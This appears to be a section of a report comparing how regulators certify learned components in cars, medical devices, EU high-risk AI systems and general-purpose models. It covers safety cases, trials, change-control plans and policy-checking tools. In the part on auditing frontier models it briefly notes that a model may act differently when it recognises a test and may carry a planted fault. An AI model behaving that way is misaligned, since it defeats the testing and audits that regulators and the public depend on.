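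In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed that their leaders would hold regular reviews. *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* (Ryan, 2026) says these reviews will track certification routes and flight deck automation. Manufacturers usually want to sell the same equipment in the US and Europe, and Bezzecchi and colleagues fear that paying for two separate approvals could make learned components uneconomic. They recommend joint pilot projects and mutual acceptance of findings. Until the agencies adopt these measures, the safest plan for a manufacturer is to keep full records of data and training for EASA, test the installed network against the FAA's six characteristics, and propose a function at level C or D with a conventional backup.

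## What the rules for cars, medical devices and general AI accept

Road vehicles, medical devices and general-purpose AI models each come under different rules from aircraft, and in some cases no outside assessor is involved. The table compares who decides, what claim they approve, what evidence they need about the learned component, and what happens when that component changes.

| Regime | Who decides | Claim | Evidence about the learned component | When the model changes |
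|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, US | The manufacturer | The vehicle meets federal equipment standards | Almost none at federal level | No new approval, unless the vehicle has an exemption |
| Cars, EU and UN rules | A national approval authority | The driving system poses no unreasonable risk | Safety case, audits, tests and monitoring | The authority reviews changes that affect the approval |
| Medical devices, US | The Food and Drug Administration | The device is safe and effective for a stated use, or equivalent to one already sold | Performance on patients or their data | New application, unless an agreed plan covers the change |
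| High-risk AI, EU | The provider or an independent body | The system meets the AI Act's requirements | Technical documents, tests and declared accuracy | New assessment after a substantial change nobody planned for |
| General-purpose models, EU | Nobody approves the model, but the AI Office supervises the provider | None | The provider's own tests and some outside ones | The provider updates its report |

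### Cars in the United States

American car makers certify their own vehicles. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, contrasts this with Europe, where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. The American standards must be specific and objective, and most of them cover equipment such as lights, mirrors and brakes. Many autonomous vehicles already meet all of these standards, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*.

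The delivery company could therefore certify its vehicle without any evidence about the camera network. That certificate would not be evidence that the braking rule is enforced or that the vehicle stops for people. The closest federal requirement is a 2024 rule on automatic emergency braking, which includes track tests with pedestrian dummies and was due to apply to new light vehicles from September 2029. A few dozen test runs would expose a network that often misses people, but they could not distinguish a miss rate of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 10,000.

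A vehicle that doesn't meet a standard, for example because it has no mirrors, needs an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In 2020 the agency granted one to the robotics company Nuro for up to 5,000 delivery vehicles with no seats and a top speed of 25 mph.

At that time, any terms attached to an exemption were fixed. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that fixed terms are often impractical because a small, low-speed service can grow into one with entirely different capabilities. The agency can now attach an operational authorisation to an exemption and change its terms as the driving system develops.

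This is a sensible way to handle updates, but it covers only vehicles with exemptions. If two companies installed the same driving system, NHTSA might review only the one whose vehicle had no mirrors. For the other, it would mostly rely on mandatory crash reports and its power to order a recall.

That may change. Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* reports that the agency is developing performance tests and behaviour standards after driverless taxis had trouble with construction zones, school buses and emergency crews.

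### Voluntary standards and one driverless safety case

Because federal law doesn't require a safety case, American companies that write one usually use voluntary standards. UL 4600, first published in 2020, covers the safety case for a whole autonomous product. The National Academies call it a good example of how to document design decisions, tests and risks so that evidence supports each claim. The standard sets no minimum performance, so two companies could both follow it and accept very different miss rates.

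Car engineers also use two older standards. ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers systems that work as intended but meet a situation beyond their abilities, such as when a camera network misses someone in dark clothes. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, builds on both for learned components. It covers their safety requirements, data, testing and monitoring, and the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. As with UL 4600, the developer has to work out how much evidence is enough.

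Aurora, an American company that makes self-driving trucks, has published its safety case framework and a report on its first driverless route, between Dallas and Houston. The top claim is that the truck is acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support this: the truck drives proficiently, it stays safe when something fails, the company keeps improving it, the truck can cope with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy.

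The truck resembles a formally constrained model. Aurora says that learned components help choose how the truck drives, and that engineers write rules, called invariants, that it must obey. As in the delivery vehicle, such rules depend on what the perception system detects.

Before the launch in May 2025, Aurora's trucks had driven about 3 million miles autonomously with a person on board. Even without a fatal crash, this distance would show only that fatal crashes happen at most once per million miles. Large trucks in the US have a fatal crash about once every 60 million miles. The people on board could also take over, so the record partly reflects their driving.

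Aurora therefore relied heavily on other evidence, including simulations of past fatal truck crashes on the route. It reported that its system would have avoided those crashes. This evidence is useful but limited, because the recorded crashes involved human drivers, and an automated truck may crash for different reasons.

The company itself decided that the safety case was complete. Later that month, it put an observer back in the driver's seat because the truck's manufacturer, not a regulator, asked it to. Outsiders can criticise the argument in a published safety case, but they usually can't check the evidence because the company keeps most of the test data private.

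### Type approval and the new UN rules

A European manufacturer applies for approval to a national authority, which examines the type of vehicle with help from a testing organisation called a technical service. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it lets manufacturers propose their own criteria for acceptable risk, but a footnote suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation.

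Showing this through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, by the Rule of Three. The suggested limit is still useful for checking a safety case. Suppose the delivery fleet drives 10,000 hours a day. The top claim of its safety case allows a collision about every ten days, or one per 100,000 hours. That would meet the limit only if at most 1 collision in 100 killed someone, which seems optimistic for people hit at up to 10 m/s. An authority could reasonably refuse approval on that basis, even if the developer had proved or measured everything it claimed.

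In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two similar sets of rules on automated driving. One is a regulation for countries that use type approval, and the other is a global technical regulation that countries with self-certification can also adopt. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, credible tests, monitoring after sale and a device that records safety data.

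The type-approval regulation, No. 185, is not yet in force. Under the United Nations treaty notice (2026), countries have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The global version leaves adoption to each country. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a country that decides it can't adopt the rules must notify the forum and explain why. Sidley thinks the US will almost certainly not copy the text into US law. China, by contrast, has a mandatory national standard, which will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation.

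The UN rules contain few pass/fail tests. Meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) show that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring. Sidley quotes a draft requirement that the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision", with no figure for how often a failure is acceptable.

This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly. A fixed test can also encourage manufacturers to prepare only for the test, so ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from an intergovernmental transport forum, recommends randomised test scenarios. But a flexible rule requires an authority that can judge a complicated argument. When Britain and Germany proposed that the UN forum set up a group on AI, they wrote that approval authorities lacked a "frame of reference" for auditing how manufacturers develop learned components,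 according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AI* (2025). A year later, Sweden was still asking for clarity on how authorities should assess AI. In April 2026, the group produced a draft reference document that lists risks at five stages, from specification to monitoring in use, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

The comparison with a "competent and careful" driver is also hard to apply. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes proposed guidance under which manufacturers may choose how to make the comparison, and no method counts as better than another. An older UN rule on automated lane keeping includes two mathematical models of such a driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) compared both models with human drivers in real near-crashes. One model generally braked later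 than the drivers had and sometimes crashed where they hadn't, while the other braked much earlier. A manufacturer's choice of model could therefore determine whether its system passes.

A separate regulation, UN No. 156, covers software updates. The manufacturer needs an approved process for managing updates and must check whether each one affects the vehicle's approval. If it does, the authority decides whether to extend the approval or require more tests. This check is difficult for a learned component, because retraining can change how the network handles people in wheelchairs without changing any code or documented function. The delivery company should treat every new set of camera weights as a change that might affect approval, and agree with the authority in advance which tests would show whether it does.

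The delivery vehicle also may not fit the UN categories, which cover passenger cars, buses, goods vehicles and some small four-wheeled vehicles. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that expert groups said delivery robots might need a new category.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI. Most reached the market through clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can instead go through De Novo review, in which the FDA decides whether general and specific controls are enough to make it safe and effective. On both routes, the evidence about the learned component mainly covers how well it performs, and the manufacturer does not have to explain the component's weights.

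IDx-DR, which the FDA authorised in 2018, is one of the best-documented examples. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office use it to check photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. The result is an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to repeat the test in 12 months, and no specialist checks it. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial.

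The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. The company froze the software before it began, and staff with no experience of retinal photography took the pictures after four hours of training. A separate reading centre diagnosed the same patients from wider photographs and detailed scans that the system never received. This is a much stronger test than asking people to label the system's own images, because the wider photographs and scans can reveal damage that those images don't show.

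For 819 patients there was both a result from the system and a reference diagnosis.

| Reference diagnosis | System said "refer" | System said "retest in 12 months" | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild damage (198 people) | 173 | 25 | 87.4% |
| Mild damage or none (621 people) | 65 | 556 | 89.5% |

After a correction for how the trial recruited patients, the figures were 87.2% and 90.7%, above the goals of 85% and 82.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure was 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true rate could be somewhat below the 85% goal.

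The system missed about one in eight patients who needed a referral, while the delivery company wants a camera network that misses one person in 10,000. How much error is acceptable depends heavily on the use. A pedestrian the cameras miss can't be checked again a year later, but patients should return for another test, and diabetic eye damage usually develops slowly. Many of the patients had also not been getting any eye exams.

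IDx-DR is also partly interpretable by design. It uses separate detectors for visible signs of disease, such as small haemorrhages, and a second learned component combines their results. This gives engineers more to check when the device makes a mistake, but the FDA authorised it mainly on the basis of the trial. The FDA has also cleared devices without this structure.

Performance in one trial is limited evidence about performance elsewhere. In 2021 Lee and colleagues tested seven retinal screening algorithms from five other companies on images from 23,724 American veterans. The least sensitive algorithm detected 51% of the patients who needed referral, and the most sensitive detected 86%. The algorithms had the same task but differed widely in quality, so an authority cannot judge one by evidence about another.

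A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA decision before making a change to a medical device that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Congress created an alternative in 2022, the predetermined change control plan, and the FDA published final guidance on its use for AI in December 2024. The plan has three parts: a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as each one passes the agreed tests and the device's intended use stays the same.

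This suits learned components because the regulator approves a limited range of changes and a way to check them, rather than one fixed set of weights. For the delivery vehicle, a similar plan might allow retraining on new images from the declared streets but not a different camera or driving in snow. Each new network would have to be tested on 30,000 fresh encounters without missing anyone.

Frequent updates would still be a problem because each new network is another chance to pass by luck. If the company submitted one a week for a year and each missed 1 person in 10,000, the chance that at least one passed would be about 93%. A plan should limit how often the company may try, or make the test stricter as the attempts add up. It should also include separate tests for small groups such as wheelchair users, since an update can make the network worse at detecting them while improving the average.

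### The EU AI Act

The AI Act classifies a system as high-risk if it is used for certain purposes, such as screening job applicants or scoring loan applications. A system is also high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that already needs an independent safety check, as many medical devices do.

Most providers in the first group assess their own systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, notes that among the listed uses only biometric systems, such as those for face recognition, can currently involve a notified body. A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products. Even a provider of biometric systems may assess its own systems if it fully applies the relevant standards. High-risk products go through their usual procedure, which often involves a notified body. "Compliant with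 the AI Act" may therefore mean that an outsider examined the system or that only its provider did.

Article 13 comes closest to requiring interpretability. It requires that users be able to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately", and that they receive instructions on matters including accuracy, known risks and human oversight. If a system gives a job applicant a score of 0.7, the employer needs to know what the score means, how often such scores are wrong and for which applicants, but the provider doesn't have to show which weights or circuits inside the network produced the score.

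Under Article 86, a person affected by certain decisions can also ask for an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Giving this explanation again doesn't require anyone to understand the whole model. The law therefore requires enough transparency to use the system properly and to challenge some of its results. This is a reasonable minimum, since a stricter rule might mostly produce plausible explanations that nobody has tested. But a certificate under the Act is not evidence that anyone understands the model.

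Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The Act mentions backup systems as one way to achieve robustness, so something like the braking layer could count as evidence. The Act does not specify an acceptable error rate.

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. But the standards are late. In October 2025, a draft on quality management became the first to go out for public comment. The European Union gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to start in August 2026. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus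 for AI approved* says work on the standards is continuing.

Until the standards are ready, an assessor has broad requirements but no agreed way to measure compliance. Even finished standards may not solve this. A standard can require a provider to measure accuracy on representative data, but someone still has to decide whether missing one person in 10,000 is acceptable.

Under Article 43, a provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning in use, changes don't count as substantial if the provider planned them before the first assessment and described them in the technical documents. This resembles the FDA's change control plan, except that a provider that assesses itself both writes and approves the plan.

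A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the duties start can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This avoids disruption, but it also discourages providers from fixing a flawed model, because a large repair could make all the requirements apply. The rules would be better if they treated repairs that only fix a safety fault more leniently than changes that add new functions.

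Most of these duties would not directly apply to the delivery vehicle. The Act leaves the detailed requirements for road vehicles to vehicle law, and the 2026 amendment leaves those for machinery to the machinery rules. A small robot outside the vehicle categories could count as machinery. The Commission has to add AI requirements to the machinery rules in time for August 2028.

Those rules, which start to apply in January 2027, require a notified body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". It is debatable whether this covers a camera network that stops learning before the company installs it. The company would be wise to ask early, because the answer could determine whether anyone outside the company examines the network.

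### General-purpose models

No authority in the EU approves a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, before its release. Providers have duties under the AI Act, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers. The 2026 amendment did not postpone these duties (Steptoe, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, 2026). The Commission's AI Office took on its full enforcement role on 2 August 2026.

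The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its safety chapter covers four main risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. A provider that signs the chapter must write a safety framework, test its model and send the AI Office a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider can't find qualified ones. If the model or its risks change enough to undermine the report's reasoning, the provider must update the report.

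Following the code therefore supports a claim about process and gives some evidence about the model's behaviour. The European Union states that such codes have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The report should also specify how the provider intends the model to behave. But these specifications are written in ordinary language and include principles, such as honesty, that need judgement to apply, so no verifier could check a model against one.

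*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) argues for giving outsiders a much larger role and proposes four assurance levels for AI companies. The lowest is close to the limited outside testing that companies already arrange, and the highest is meant to be strong enough for governments to rely on in a treaty. More access would let auditors see training records and internal tests. This matters because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and testing may never reveal a planted fault.

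Auditors would still face the limits of sampling. If a model never broke a particular rule in 3,000 independent tests, the Rule of Three would support a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a model that handles 100 million similar requests a day could still break the rule 100,000 times a day. An audit can usefully show that a company looked for problems competently and reported them honestly, but it can't show that the model always follows the rule.

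No authority or accredited body seems to certify that a language model complies with a formal specification. Some AI companies hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard covers how an organisation manages AI. A company can meet it with any model, as long as it manages the risks in the required way.

### Products that check answers against a policy

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock Guardrails product, come closer to certifying what a model says. They compare a chatbot's answers with a company's written policy. A language model first translates the policy into logical rules, which the company should review. When the chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into logic, and a solver determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or is merely consistent with them.

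The solver's final step can be mathematically exact, but the translations before it can't be. If a shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days of delivery and the translation says 30 days from the order, the solver will confirm wrong answers with a valid proof. The delivery vehicle has the same problem with its "person ahead" signal. The problem can be easier to manage for the shop, because a person can read the translated rules once before anyone uses them, although nobody can read the translation of every answer.

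Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy", which is a best case. A checker can be 99% accurate overall and still miss many violations. Suppose 200 of 10,000 answers break the policy. A checker that approved 100 of them and judged every other answer correctly would have 99% accuracy. A buyer should ask for the share of violations the checker misses and the share of compliant answers it rejects, measured on the buyer's own policy by someone other than the seller.

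Independent evidence about such products is scarce, but Yu, Kim and Choi's results for policy gates, described earlier, give reason for caution. Their gates enforced rules drafted by a language model, yet still let through some tool calls that broke the reference policy. Tool calls have a fixed format, and a chatbot's free-text answers are probably harder to translate.

The checks are still useful because they can catch errors that another language model would overlook, and they show which rule an answer broke, so the company can correct the answer or the rule. An assessor could certify that the solver applies the reviewed rules correctly to the translated answer. To certify that the answers customers receive follow the policy, the assessor would also need a measured error rate for the translation, and would need to measure it again whenever the company changed the policy or the seller updated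 the translation model.
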